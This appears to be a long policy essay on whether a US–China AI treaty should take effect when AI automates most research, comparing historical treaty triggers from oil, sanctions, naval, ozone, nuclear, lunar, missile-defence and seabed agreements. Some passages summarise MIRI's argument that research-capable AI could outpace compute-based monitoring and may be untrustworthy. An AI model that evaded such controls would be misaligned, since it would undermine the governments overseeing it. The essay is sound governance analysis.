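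The veil of uncertainty is probably thin in this case. Brennan and Buchanan's reasoning works best for rules that are general and nearly permanent, whereas this rule would apply mainly to two countries and perhaps only once. Both governments can also see that the United States is ahead today, by about eight months on IFP's estimate. This known gap has the same effect as unequal costs in Kolstad's model, where a large enough difference makes a payment necessary again even before the veil lifts. Still, three years is a long time in AI, and a small American lead today doesn't determine who will lead then. The veil gets thinner as the milestone approaches, which is a reason for governments to sign soon.

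### Learning more first

Governments that wait will also know more about how automated research affects the pace of progress, which safeguards work and what inspectors can see. Numbers written into a treaty now could be badly wrong within a few years, as Miotti's compute thresholds were.

Treaty negotiators often have to make commitments under uncertainty. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004 in the United Nations' treaty series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) reports that 60% of them involved high uncertainty, meaning that later events could greatly change who gained from the agreement, or that nobody could be sure how it would work in practice.

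States mostly hedge against this by limiting how long they are bound. According to Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016), just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones have an end date. The book's chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* reports that 70% of the sample let a party withdraw and 19% have an escape clause, which excuses a party from its duties in certain circumstances. Only 13 agreements have no end date, withdrawal clause or escape clause. In the earlier *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos found that states choose a fixed term more often when they are more uncertain or more averse to risk, and less often when fixed terms are burdensome.

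A fixed term can make an agreement acceptable to countries that would reject a permanent one. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers were growing fast and wanted room to grow further. Both groups could sign the agreement because it would expire. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the first agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one. Similarly, China might tolerate limits that preserve an American lead in AI for two years, but would never accept them indefinitely.

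This evidence supports flexible treaties, but it doesn't particularly support postponed duties. Koremenos's figures count ways for a duty to end, not duties that start late. A two-year slowdown beginning now, with an option to renew, would fit the findings at least as well as a dormant agreement. Koremenos also compares some agreements to what economists call an experience good, something whose quality people can judge only by using it. The parties to a dormant agreement would learn about AI while they waited, but little about whether the agreement worked. However, governments would have to renegotiate a renewable treaty each time it expired, and one expiry could fall just as a country was pulling ahead.

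### A clear moment to act

Forethought argues that a declared threshold would also give politicians a date on which to act. Any treaty does this to some extent, because it enters into force on a particular day, but a milestone would add visible proof. An expert panel's announcement that AI now does most of a laboratory's research could persuade people who were unconvinced by forecasts.

Opponents of deferral think that by the time the evidence is good enough to convince everybody, it will be too late to use it, because the dangerous system might already exist.

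### MIRI's case for acting first

The most detailed version of the opposing case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its November paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt the advance of general AI, possibly for decades.

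The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Existing models could stay in use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The coalition would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, since better algorithms could undo the limits on computing power. It would lift the restrictions only under conditions such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend).

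Scher and colleagues object to pausing later because nobody can reliably predict when AI will acquire dangerous capabilities. In a talk about an earlier draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, which is a reason to brake now.

Scher and colleagues also think that the halt itself becomes harder to enforce once a dangerous system exists. Before that point, inspectors can concentrate on training. Afterwards they must also control how people run the finished system, which takes more intrusive inspection. A system that can do AI research adds a further problem, because it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on chips. This is a direct objection to using research automation as a trigger, since the agreement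 would activate just as inspecting training, the easiest form of control, stopped being enough. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before any such system exists.

Delay makes monitoring harder even without a breakthrough. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, so inspectors must watch ever smaller groups of chips. After three years, a group one twenty-seventh the size would be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself. During a delay, chips also spread, and governments might start building secret facilities, which Scher and colleagues thought probably did not yet exist on a large scale in 2025.

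Governments would also need time to put a halt into practice. The draft's timetable for finding chips closely follows how long each group would take to reach the 10^24 limit:

| Size of group (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach the limit | Deadline for registering groups of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

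Even this schedule assumes that governments have already been tracking groups of more than 1,000 chips. If the parties to a conditional agreement started counting chips only when the trigger fired, they could miss the early deadlines while AI was doing its own research. They could avoid this by registering chips from the day they signed and postponing only the slowdown.

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages for introducing an agreement gradually, which they call one possible path and not a recommendation. In the first stage, the United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification. In the second, they set up secure channels between officials, make yearly confidential disclosures about high-consequence systems, and give notice of major training runs. In the third, they negotiate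 limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. The world spends the fifth solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, then builds it safely in the sixth.

This is a little like a conditional agreement, but the parties move from one stage to the next as political will rises, rather than when AI reaches a measured level of capability. A government could stop after the second stage without breaking a promise, whereas under a standby obligation it would at least have accepted the later duty in advance.

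Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors. It could also help authoritarian governments, although they think the present course is worse in that respect. They think restricting research is normally a bad idea, and Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

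Leaving the agreement would also be hard. It has no end date, and a government that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. These strict terms make sense if one defector can endanger everyone, but they would make governments warier of signing, and they run against the pattern Koremenos found, in which uncertain states ask for a fixed term.

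In the calculation above, Scher and colleagues think that *L* is enormous and *q* is low, and that a slowdown requires more sacrifice and achieves less the longer governments wait. If they are right about even part of this, an immediate treaty is much better than a deferred one, provided that governments will sign it. They concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign. MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote in its summary of the report that the task is likely to be easier the sooner it starts. By Amodei's dating, AI research sped up drastically within a year of the report's publication, which strengthens the argument against waiting but also means that the agreement would now come later than its drafters intended.

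Supporters of deferral might reply that the AI that triggers the agreement could help make AI safe, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this because early systems of that kind may not be good enough to solve the problem and may not be trustworthy, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build.

### Signing cheaply

If postponed duties are easier to accept, one reason may be that governments expect never to perform them. That expectation would raise the chance of a signature, *s*, but lower the chance of compliance, *q*. Koremenos describes a similar problem in human rights law, where the United States may be willing to ratify a permanent treaty because its vague text requires little change in behaviour. On Koremenos's reading, the coffee agreements, which each lasted only a few years, were arguably a deeper commitment than the permanent convention against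 racial discrimination.

A rival could learn little from a signature on an agreement that requires nothing yet. Drafters could require modest steps immediately, such as registering chips or rehearsing a halt to a training run. Some governments would refuse, but a government that won't open a data centre to inspectors today is unlikely to slow its best AI laboratory later. Even a sincere signatory may be tempted to break its promise once the milestone is reached.

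A future treaty might also give governments a reason to delay rules they could adopt now. A minister who doesn't want to impose audits this year could say that the international agreement will deal with the matter. Forethought's answer, that a planned convention would encourage early regulation, is less convincing for a milestone that has no date and may never arrive. AI could also do serious harm without automating research, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and an agreement with only a research trigger would not activate in response.

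## How have treaties with a built-in trigger worked?

Governments have written triggers into treaties on warships, oil, chemicals, nuclear accidents and sanctions. The five cases below differ in who declares that the trigger has been met and in whether anyone can stop the resulting action. They are too few to estimate a success rate, but several failed at a point that the drafters of an AI agreement could easily overlook.

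### The oil treaty, which starts unless members stop it

When Arab producers cut oil exports in 1973, the industrial countries tried to organise a joint response through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but could not because it needed unanimity. In 1974 they created the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its founding treaty, since amended several times and now the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), is an example of automatic activation.

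The main trigger is a fall in the group's daily oil supplies equal to at least 7% of its normal consumption. It also applies if members "can reasonably be expected" to suffer such a fall. Each member must then cut its consumption by 7%, and the members share out the available oil. If the loss reaches 12%, the required cut rises to 10%. A separate trigger protects a single member whose consumption drops by more than 7%. That member absorbs the first 7%, and the others make up the rest.

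Suppose the group normally uses 1,000 barrels a day and loses 100 of them. The 7% cut brings consumption down to 930 barrels, supplies are 900, and members take the missing 30 from their reserves, in proportion to the reserves each must hold. A member that normally uses 100 barrels and must hold a tenth of the reserves is entitled to 90, which is its reduced consumption of 93 less the 3 it takes from its reserves. If it has 95, it must pass on five, and if it has only 80, it can claim ten. The formula assumes that each member has cut its demand and drawn on its reserves, so a member that hasn't gets no extra oil. The treaty has no formal penalties beyond this.

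The IEA's Secretariat, a staff of international civil servants, determines whether a shortfall has occurred or is coming. Governments then have about eight days to review the finding. Unless they vote to stop the measures, cut them back or change the deadline, every member must put them into effect within another 15 days. Stopping them takes 22 of the 29 countries listed in the 2018 text, and those countries must together hold 60% of the total vote, which is weighted partly by oil consumption. Refusing help to a single member takes 26 countries. The United States has 45 of the 187 weighted votes, so it cannot block the measures alone. Once the Secretariat finds that the shortage has eased, the measures lapse unless a similar majority votes to keep them.

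The IEA explains in a history of its first two decades that its founders wanted a technical decision first, with politics coming in only if a large majority objected. Even so, whether the 7% threshold has been met is partly a matter of judgement, because the Secretariat has to estimate how much oil the world has lost and compare it with a forecast of what would otherwise have arrived.

### Sweden's request, and the closure of Hormuz

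The trigger was tested early, when Iranian oil exports virtually stopped in December 1978. By March 1979 some members had lost more than 7% of their supplies, although the group as a whole had not. In May, Sweden asked for the single-country measures, but a member's request does not start the automatic process. If the Secretariat makes no finding, the country that wants help needs a majority of governments to agree that the conditions are met, and Sweden did not have that majority.

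The governments sent the case back to the Secretariat, which blamed the shortage on a hard winter, Swedish price controls and technical trouble with Soviet deliveries. Oil companies offered to consider helping, the shortage eased, and the IEA never activated the measures. A year later its executive director wrote to members that the sharing system was meant for embargoes, wars and major natural disasters, not for strikes, ordinary market movements or shortages that would soon end. The trigger had looked numerical, but it now also depended on the cause of the shortage.

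In March 1979, IEA members promised to cut their combined demand by two million barrels a day, about 5% of consumption. The promise was political and set no amount for any one country. By the agency's own account, this made it hard to hold anyone responsible. Oil prices doubled during the year. When the agency prepared for the Gulf War in 1991, it set an amount for each country.

That 1991 plan was the first of six *collective actions*, in which members agree, case by case, to release emergency stocks or take other steps. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists the others, which followed Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, the Libyan civil war in 2011, Russia's invasion of Ukraine (twice in 2022) and the war in the Middle East in March 2026. It describes none of them as an activation of the 1974 sharing system. The agency had never used that system when it wrote its history,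 and apparently has not used it since.

The 2026 war should have been the case the founders had in mind. According to the IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026), shipments of about 20 million barrels a day through the Strait of Hormuz fell almost to nothing, and the world lost more supply than in 1973. The world uses a little over 100 million barrels a day, so even half of that loss, spread evenly, would have exceeded the 7% trigger. A proper calculation would allow for rerouted cargoes and members' own production, but the trigger was probably not far off. Instead of activating it, all 32 members agreed on 11 March to release 400 million barrels, about a fifth of their stocks (BusinessWorld, 2026). The IEA offered ways of cutting demand as options for governments, businesses and households, whereas the treaty would have made cuts compulsory.

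Governments prefer the looser method because they can use it when the loss is well below 7%, as in 1991. Each can also choose measures that suit it, and none has to ration fuel at home because of a figure published by the IEA. An IEA pamphlet carried by the US Department of Energy (2013) describes these flexible arrangements as a supplement to the treaty, but they seem to have replaced its trigger in practice.

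The drawback is that governments must decide anew each time. When asked in March 2026 what would prompt another release, the agency's head named no price level and said the agency would assess the market and consult its members. Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports that seven months after the decision, members had released about 330 million barrels and some planned to give more than they had pledged. The response was large but slow to finish, and it required unanimous consent.

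The parts of the treaty that always apply have worked better than the trigger. Members must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, and without those stocks there would have been little to release in 2026. Member governments and oil companies supply data every month. The agency started more detailed reporting in 1979 and 1990, and found it useful both times. It has also run regular exercises for officials since 2002.

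The companies feared that pooling information and redirecting cargoes would break competition law, and some delayed taking part until Washington and Brussels dealt with the problem. Congress passed a temporary antitrust defence in 1975, and during the 1990–91 crisis the companies worried that it would expire. AI companies asked to slow down together might raise the same objection, and a government that hadn't settled it beforehand would lose time once the agreement was triggered.

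### Iran and the reversed veto

In July 2015, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed a deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme and prepared for lifting sanctions (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal. The drafters therefore included a procedure, known as *snapback*, that let a veto restore sanctions instead of blocking them.

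Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Britain, France or the United States could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this.

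The resolution did not require the accuser to prove a breach. It set no numerical threshold, and no inspector or court had to confirm the breach, although the accuser could draw on reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

Governments disagreed about who had the right to allege a violation. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 but tried to use snapback to restore UN sanctions in August 2020, arguing that the Security Council resolution still named it as a participant. Most Council members replied that a country that had left the deal could not use its procedures. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost all other governments carried on as before.

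Britain, France and Germany had a better claim when they sent their notification on 28 August 2025, but they were short of time because the arrangement was due to expire on 18 October. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes out of 15. A week later the Council rejected a proposal by Russia and China for a delay until 18 April 2026 to leave room for diplomacy, as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) describes. That proposal also got four votes. Both fell well short of passing, so no permanent member had to use its veto. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

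The procedure worked as its drafters intended, changing the legal position without anyone's consent, but Iran, Russia and China refused to accept the result. They argued that the notification was void because the three European states had themselves broken the deal and skipped its dispute process. In October they declared that the resolution had expired on schedule. The European Union and Britain reimposed their sanctions, but China, the main buyer of Iranian oil, regarded the UN measures as having no legal force, and snapback could not make a large trading partner enforce them.

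Under a reversed veto between the United States and China, the duties would start unless both governments agreed to stop them. Either government could therefore start them with an accusation, true or false, a side effect the reversed veto didn't have in the Council. A shared trigger would restrain this a little because the accuser would also have to slow down, whereas the European states gave up much less by accusing Iran. But a country whose own progress had stalled might not mind a slowdown that bound both sides.

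### Warships, where the trigger released states from their limits

The naval treaties of the 1930s had triggers that relaxed limits rather than imposing them. The London treaty of 1930 capped the American, British and Japanese fleets. Under its *escalator clause*, a party could exceed its cap if, in its own opinion, shipbuilding by an outside country had "materially affected" its national security. The others could then make proportionate increases.

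Britain used the clause in July 1936 because of the new German fleet, and Time reported that Japan replied stiffly. Britain could then keep an extra 40,000 tons of old destroyers, which entitled Japan to an increase as well. Japan apparently wanted to take part of its share as submarines, and the United States objected. At the start of 1937, as the treaty expired, Japan invoked the clause to keep 15,000 tons of old submarines, according to *NAVAL FREEDOM*, an item in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Germany's naval building had led both Britain and Japan to increase their tonnage, although only by keeping ships that were due for scrapping.

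A second London treaty, signed in 1936 without Japan, limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan had not accepted it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. Britain had already begun new battleships with 14-inch guns and kept to that design, while the United States waited and switched to 16-inch guns.

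The tonnage limit had an escalator clause too. If an outside country ordered or built a ship over 35,000 tons, a party could notify the others, consult them for three months, and then exceed the limit as far as it thought necessary. By early 1938 the three Western navies suspected Japan of building such ships and asked for an assurance that it wasn't, which Japan declined to give. According to a US State Department telegram, a French diplomat said his government had been unable to confirm that Japan was building above the limit.

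Washington gave formal notice anyway at the end of March. France said it would not use the clause unless another European power broke the limit, and Japanese naval circles warned that American ships over 35,000 tons would compel Japan to build bigger ones, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*. Japan had already started work on the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, the previous November.

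On 30 June 1938 Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The minister in charge of the Royal Navy told Parliament the same day that Britain had wanted a lower figure and would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard, 1938). Britain also signed a similar protocol with Germany.

The consultation did some good. Three governments that could each have abandoned the limit agreed on a new one within three months, and Britain added a stricter limit of its own. However, they knew very little about the size of the ship they were responding to, and their new ceiling was almost 20,000 tons too low to match it. They also had no proof, and acted because of a refusal to answer. An AI agreement could likewise treat a refused inspection as enough to activate it, which would at least stop a party from delaying the trigger by keeping silent.

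An agreement between the United States and China might need an escalator clause, which would release them from its limits if an unrestricted laboratory in a third country passed the milestone. The naval precedent suggests that such a clause would be easy to use, since parties don't try very hard to prevent their own release.

### Ozone, where the number hardly mattered

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 5 gave a developing country ten extra years to comply if it used "less than 0.3 kilograms per capita" of the main ones each year, chiefly the CFCs found in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that exceeded this limit lost the extra time and had to follow the rich countries' timetable. This is the most purely numerical of the five triggers. Governments report their own consumption, the treaty's secretariat divides it by population, and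 a meeting of the parties deals with doubtful cases.

A few richer developing countries were over the threshold at first and didn't get the grace period until their consumption fell. The threshold was generous for the largest countries. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have used some 330,000 tonnes a year and still qualified, slightly more than the whole United States used in 1986. It used less than 60,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s.

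Fixed dates restrained China and India much more than the ceiling did. Developing countries had to freeze their use of CFCs in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. In 1990 the parties created a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. If a developing country cannot comply because the promised money or technology hasn't arrived, it may say so, and the other parties must meet to consider the matter before they can begin proceedings against it. Iran felt it had nowhere to take its own complaint.

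This is the most successful of the five treaties, but the trigger contributed little to its success. The treaty does show that governments will accept a postponed duty and later perform it, at least when they know the date, can buy a substitute for what they give up, and get help with the cost. An AI research milestone has no set date, and governments can't buy a substitute for being ahead in AI.

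Each country reports its own figures, so cheating could go unnoticed, as it did for a while. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They could detect and trace the emissions only because the gas escapes into air that anybody can sample.

### Nuclear accidents, where the state at fault decides

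The Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 until monitors in Sweden picked up the radiation. Five months later, governments opened the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident for signature. It requires a state to warn its neighbours "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, after an accident that may send radioactive material across a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

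The convention does not define "radiological safety significance" or give a dose or quantity of material that would meet it. The state where the accident happened judges this first, and it usually has both the best information and the strongest reason to play the accident down. A vague phrase was easier to agree on in a few months than a number would have been, and it covers accidents that nobody thought of in 1986. The duty to report does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons, though states may report them voluntarily.

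In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. Scientists used wind patterns to trace it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant called Mayak. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no state reported one. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if the release was its own. Because of how the duty was worded, a state could stay silent and other states could not show that it had broken a rule.

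Cautious governments report more than they need to when a treaty's trigger is loosely defined. In June 2008 Slovenia alerted its neighbours and the European Union to a coolant leak at its Krško power station, although no radiation escaped. Secretive governments report less under the same definition, and they are the ones a treaty mainly needs to bind.

A duty to notify the other side of any "significant" advance in AI research automation would have the same weakness. An unreported advance would also be harder to detect, because it would not send radiation across the border.

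### What separates the cases

| Agreement | Trigger | Who decides | What follows | When tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Energy Program, 1974 | Oil loss of 7% or 12% | Secretariat, unless a large majority of members objects | Compulsory demand cuts and sharing | Sweden's 1979 request failed; looser stock releases used since 1991 |
| Iran snapback, 2015 | A state's belief that another has seriously broken the deal | The accuser, unless the Security Council votes to keep sanctions lifted | Old UN sanctions return | Took effect in September 2025; Iran, Russia and China rejected it |
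| London naval treaties, 1930 and 1936 | Building by an outside country | Each party for itself, after notice | Release from limits | Used in 1936, 1937 and 1938 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 0.3 kg of the main chemicals per person | Reported figures, then a meeting of the parties | Loss of a ten-year delay | Affected only a few countries |
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | Accident of possible "radiological safety significance" abroad | The state where it happened | Duty to warn | No state reported the 2017 ruthenium release |

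Numerical thresholds help less than one might expect. The oil treaty has precise thresholds and detailed rules for calculating them, but its members still argued about what had caused Sweden's shortage. Snapback had no numerical threshold and took effect in 30 days.

The more important difference is who starts the process. Automatic activation makes an agreement harder to block only once somebody has done so. The Secretariat never made the finding that would have required Sweden's partners to vote, and Russia never sent a notification in 2017. But with snapback, three governments wanted the sanctions back and needed nobody's permission to begin. An AI agreement that required 90% of a panel to vote to stop the duties could still fail if the panel's staff found reasons not to report a result, and both governments might welcome the delay.

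The oil treaty's voting rule also depends on having many members. When 22 of 29 countries must object, one government acting in its own interest has little influence. The rule would not work between the United States and China alone, because with two votes each would have a veto over either starting the duties or stopping them, and neither is likely to let other countries outvote it. An agreement between them would therefore depend almost entirely on who makes the finding, and on whether both governments trust that body before they know what it will find.

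No trigger in the five cases forced a great power to accept a burdensome limit that it opposed at the time. Great powers used the naval clauses to free themselves from limits, and snapback restored UN sanctions on Iran, which had no seat on the Security Council. In 2026 the oil importers faced roughly the kind of shortage for which they had designed their binding procedure, but they chose to negotiate instead of using it.

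## What happened when treaties waited for a technology to arrive?

Treaties on oil embargoes and oversized battleships dealt with things governments had already seen. Nobody has yet seen a laboratory run entirely by AI, so the closest precedents are treaties that waited for a technology that did not yet exist. Three such treaties concerned mining the Moon, shooting down missiles with lasers, and mining the deep seabed. In each case, the parties put off the hardest questions until the technology was nearer, mostly leaving them to later negotiation.

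The oil treaty's compulsory cuts were a *triggered duty to act*. A *triggered duty to negotiate* requires governments to start talks, and they settle what anyone must do only if the talks succeed. In a 1931 case about a closed railway line between Lithuania and Poland, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach agreement.

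### The Moon

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), usually called the Moon Agreement, makes lunar resources the "common heritage of mankind". Article 11(5) commits the parties to set up an international regime to govern the exploitation of these resources "as such exploitation is about to become feasible".

The drafters listed the regime's purposes, which include safe development and equitable sharing of the benefits. Developing countries and countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon would get special consideration. The drafters did not settle whether a mining company would need a licence, what it would pay or who would run the regime.

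The treaty also does not define "feasible." Engineers might be able to extract water from lunar ice decades before anyone could do it at a profit. In 2020 NASA contracted to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, one of which asked for a dollar. A lawyer could call those purchases exploitation or a publicity exercise, and the treaty does not appoint anyone to decide.

Article 18 comes closest to a decision rule. It called for the General Assembly to consider revising the treaty ten years after it came into force. That date fell in 1994, and the Assembly left the treaty unchanged. The parties can also call a review conference, which must consider Article 11(5), if a third of them (six of the current 17) request one and a majority (nine) agree. They could do this now, but the resulting regime would bind only them.

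The countries that could mine the Moon are not parties to the Moon Agreement. The treaty came into force in 1984, when Austria became the fifth country to ratify it, and had 18 parties in January 2018, according to Mayer (2022), in *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later*. None of the 18 launched its own astronauts or planned to. Saudi Arabia has since withdrawn. The United States and the Soviet Union helped negotiate the text but never signed it, while France and India signed but did not ratify it.

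Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) found that most of the objections concern the common-heritage principle, although they think most of the criticism is unjustified. In the United States, the L5 Society, which campaigned for space settlement, lobbied against the treaty because it feared that other governments would control what American companies dug up. American negotiators said that countries could mine while they waited for the regime, but opponents doubted that any company would invest on those terms.

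The Moon Agreement failed mainly because the United States and the Soviet Union did not join, so a better definition of "feasible" or a panel to apply it would have made little difference. This is a problem for the argument that governments accept duties more readily when they are uncertain how those duties will affect them. In 1979 nobody knew whether the Moon held anything worth mining, although it was clear which two countries could get there. Both still refused a dormant, vague duty that required only talks, largely because the drafters had already fixed one principle of the eventual deal.

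### Missile defences of an unknown kind

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. It allowed each country a small number of fixed sites on land, with interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned both countries from developing, testing or deploying defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

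The negotiators knew that lasers might one day replace interceptors, and they covered this possibility in Agreed Statement D (FAS, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972). If someone created defences "based on other physical principles", specific limits on them "would be subject to discussion" in the treaty's consultative commission and to agreement through its amendment procedure.

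Hardly anyone argued about this for eleven years. Then in 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included lasers in space. On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty permitted the United States to develop and test such weapons. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had worked out the legal case. He accepted that neither country could deploy a new kind of defence without the other's agreement, so the dispute was about building and testing one.

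Supporters of the new, "broad" reading started from Article II, which defines an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. They argued that the bans in Article V covered only the technology of 1972, because otherwise the negotiators would have had no reason to write Statement D, which restricts only deployment. Sofaer added that, according to the secret negotiating record, the Soviet side had resisted a ban on developing future devices, so it would be odd to hold the United States to one.

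Defenders of the traditional, "narrow" reading replied that the word "currently" marks the list as an example. On this reading, any system meant to stop strategic missiles is an ABM system. Statement D is still not redundant, because the treaty let both countries develop fixed, land-based defences, and without Statement D either could have installed lasers at a permitted site. Officials had also told the Senate in 1972, before it approved the treaty, that the ban covered lasers in space. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected the broad reading, though Paul Nitze, another delegate, came to support it.

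The narrow reading looks stronger. According to its opening words, Statement D is meant to ensure that the parties keep their promise not to deploy defences beyond the permitted ones. It would be strange for a statement with that purpose to allow lasers to be tested in orbit.

The two governments never settled the question together. About a week after McFarlane's interview, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the broad reading was justified but that the programme would keep to the narrow one. In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn published a long study of the record, concluding that Sofaer was wrong, and Congress limited the programme's funding to tests that fitted the narrow reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in July 1993. Congress was the main constraint on the American government. The Soviet Union had objected from the start, but it had no court to go to, and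 the consultative commission could act only if both sides agreed.

The dispute arose even though the trigger was never met, since nobody created a working defence of the kind Statement D describes. It was about what a country could do while developing one. An agreement that activates when AI can do most of a laboratory's research would raise the same question about systems just below the threshold, which companies would be building and testing every month. Governments may also read a clause differently once they have a programme to protect. The broad reading appeared two years after Reagan's speech, when the narrow one had become inconvenient.

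The treaty's definition of the defences it covered also caused trouble later. It included defences against strategic missiles but not against shorter-range ones, and by the 1990s the same interceptor might be able to stop both. A joint statement from 1997, in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), barred both countries from testing the faster interceptors against target missiles that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or had a range of more than 3,500 kilometres. The two presidents also revived the phrase "other physical principles" to rule out substitutes for interceptors in space.

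The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes how the agreements divided interceptors into two categories. Interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second would be free of the treaty's limits if they kept to those targets, but each country would judge for itself whether its faster interceptors complied. So after 25 years, the parties had a numerical test only for the easy cases. That test never took effect because the Clinton administration did not send the agreements to the Senate.

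### The seabed's two-year rule

Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the floor of the deep Pacific. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national waters is also common heritage, and a company needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority to mine it. Industrial countries disliked the original terms, so negotiators rewrote them in 1994.

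The governments that negotiated the 1994 agreement on seabed mining did not know when mining would become practical, and they left the detailed rules for later. Unlike the drafters of the Moon Agreement, they limited the delay. Paragraph 15 of the annex, in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), lets the Council of the International Seabed Authority start writing rules when it thinks they are needed or when it decides that commercial mining is imminent. A government can also request them if one of its companies intends to apply for a mining contract, and the Council then has two years to finish. If it misses the deadline while an application is pending, it "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the company's plan.

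This is a good trigger because it depends on a letter from one government, so nobody has to judge what is feasible. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, sent the letter in June 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The two-year period began on 9 July.

The Council missed the deadline. Twelve days later, in a decision on paragraph 15, the International Seabed Authority (2023) repeated that nobody should mine commercially without rules and promised further talks on what the paragraph meant. Governments disagreed about whether it obliged the Council to approve a plan or allowed the Council to consider one and refuse it. In a second decision that day, the Authority said it now aimed to adopt the rules at its thirtieth session, in 2025. No company had yet applied for approval of a plan. The Metals Company's chief executive called commercial mining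 a question of "when — rather than if", according to Mongabay's *Deep sea mining rules delayed two more years mining start remains unclear* (2023).

The voting rules help explain the delay. Under the Convention, the Council can adopt mining rules only by consensus, so any of its 36 members can hold them up. Rejecting a mining plan is much harder. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan, it goes ahead unless two-thirds of the Council vote against it, including a majority in each of the chambers into which members divide for voting. Some chambers have only four members, so two supporters in one of them could save a plan. A recommended plan also passes if the Council does not act on it within a set period, normally 60 days.

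It is less clear how this procedure fits with provisional approval under paragraph 15. But governments that wanted strict rules had reason to fear the deadline and responded by disputing what it required. The two-year limit probably sped up the drafting, since the Council agreed on a timetable of further meetings as soon as the limit expired.

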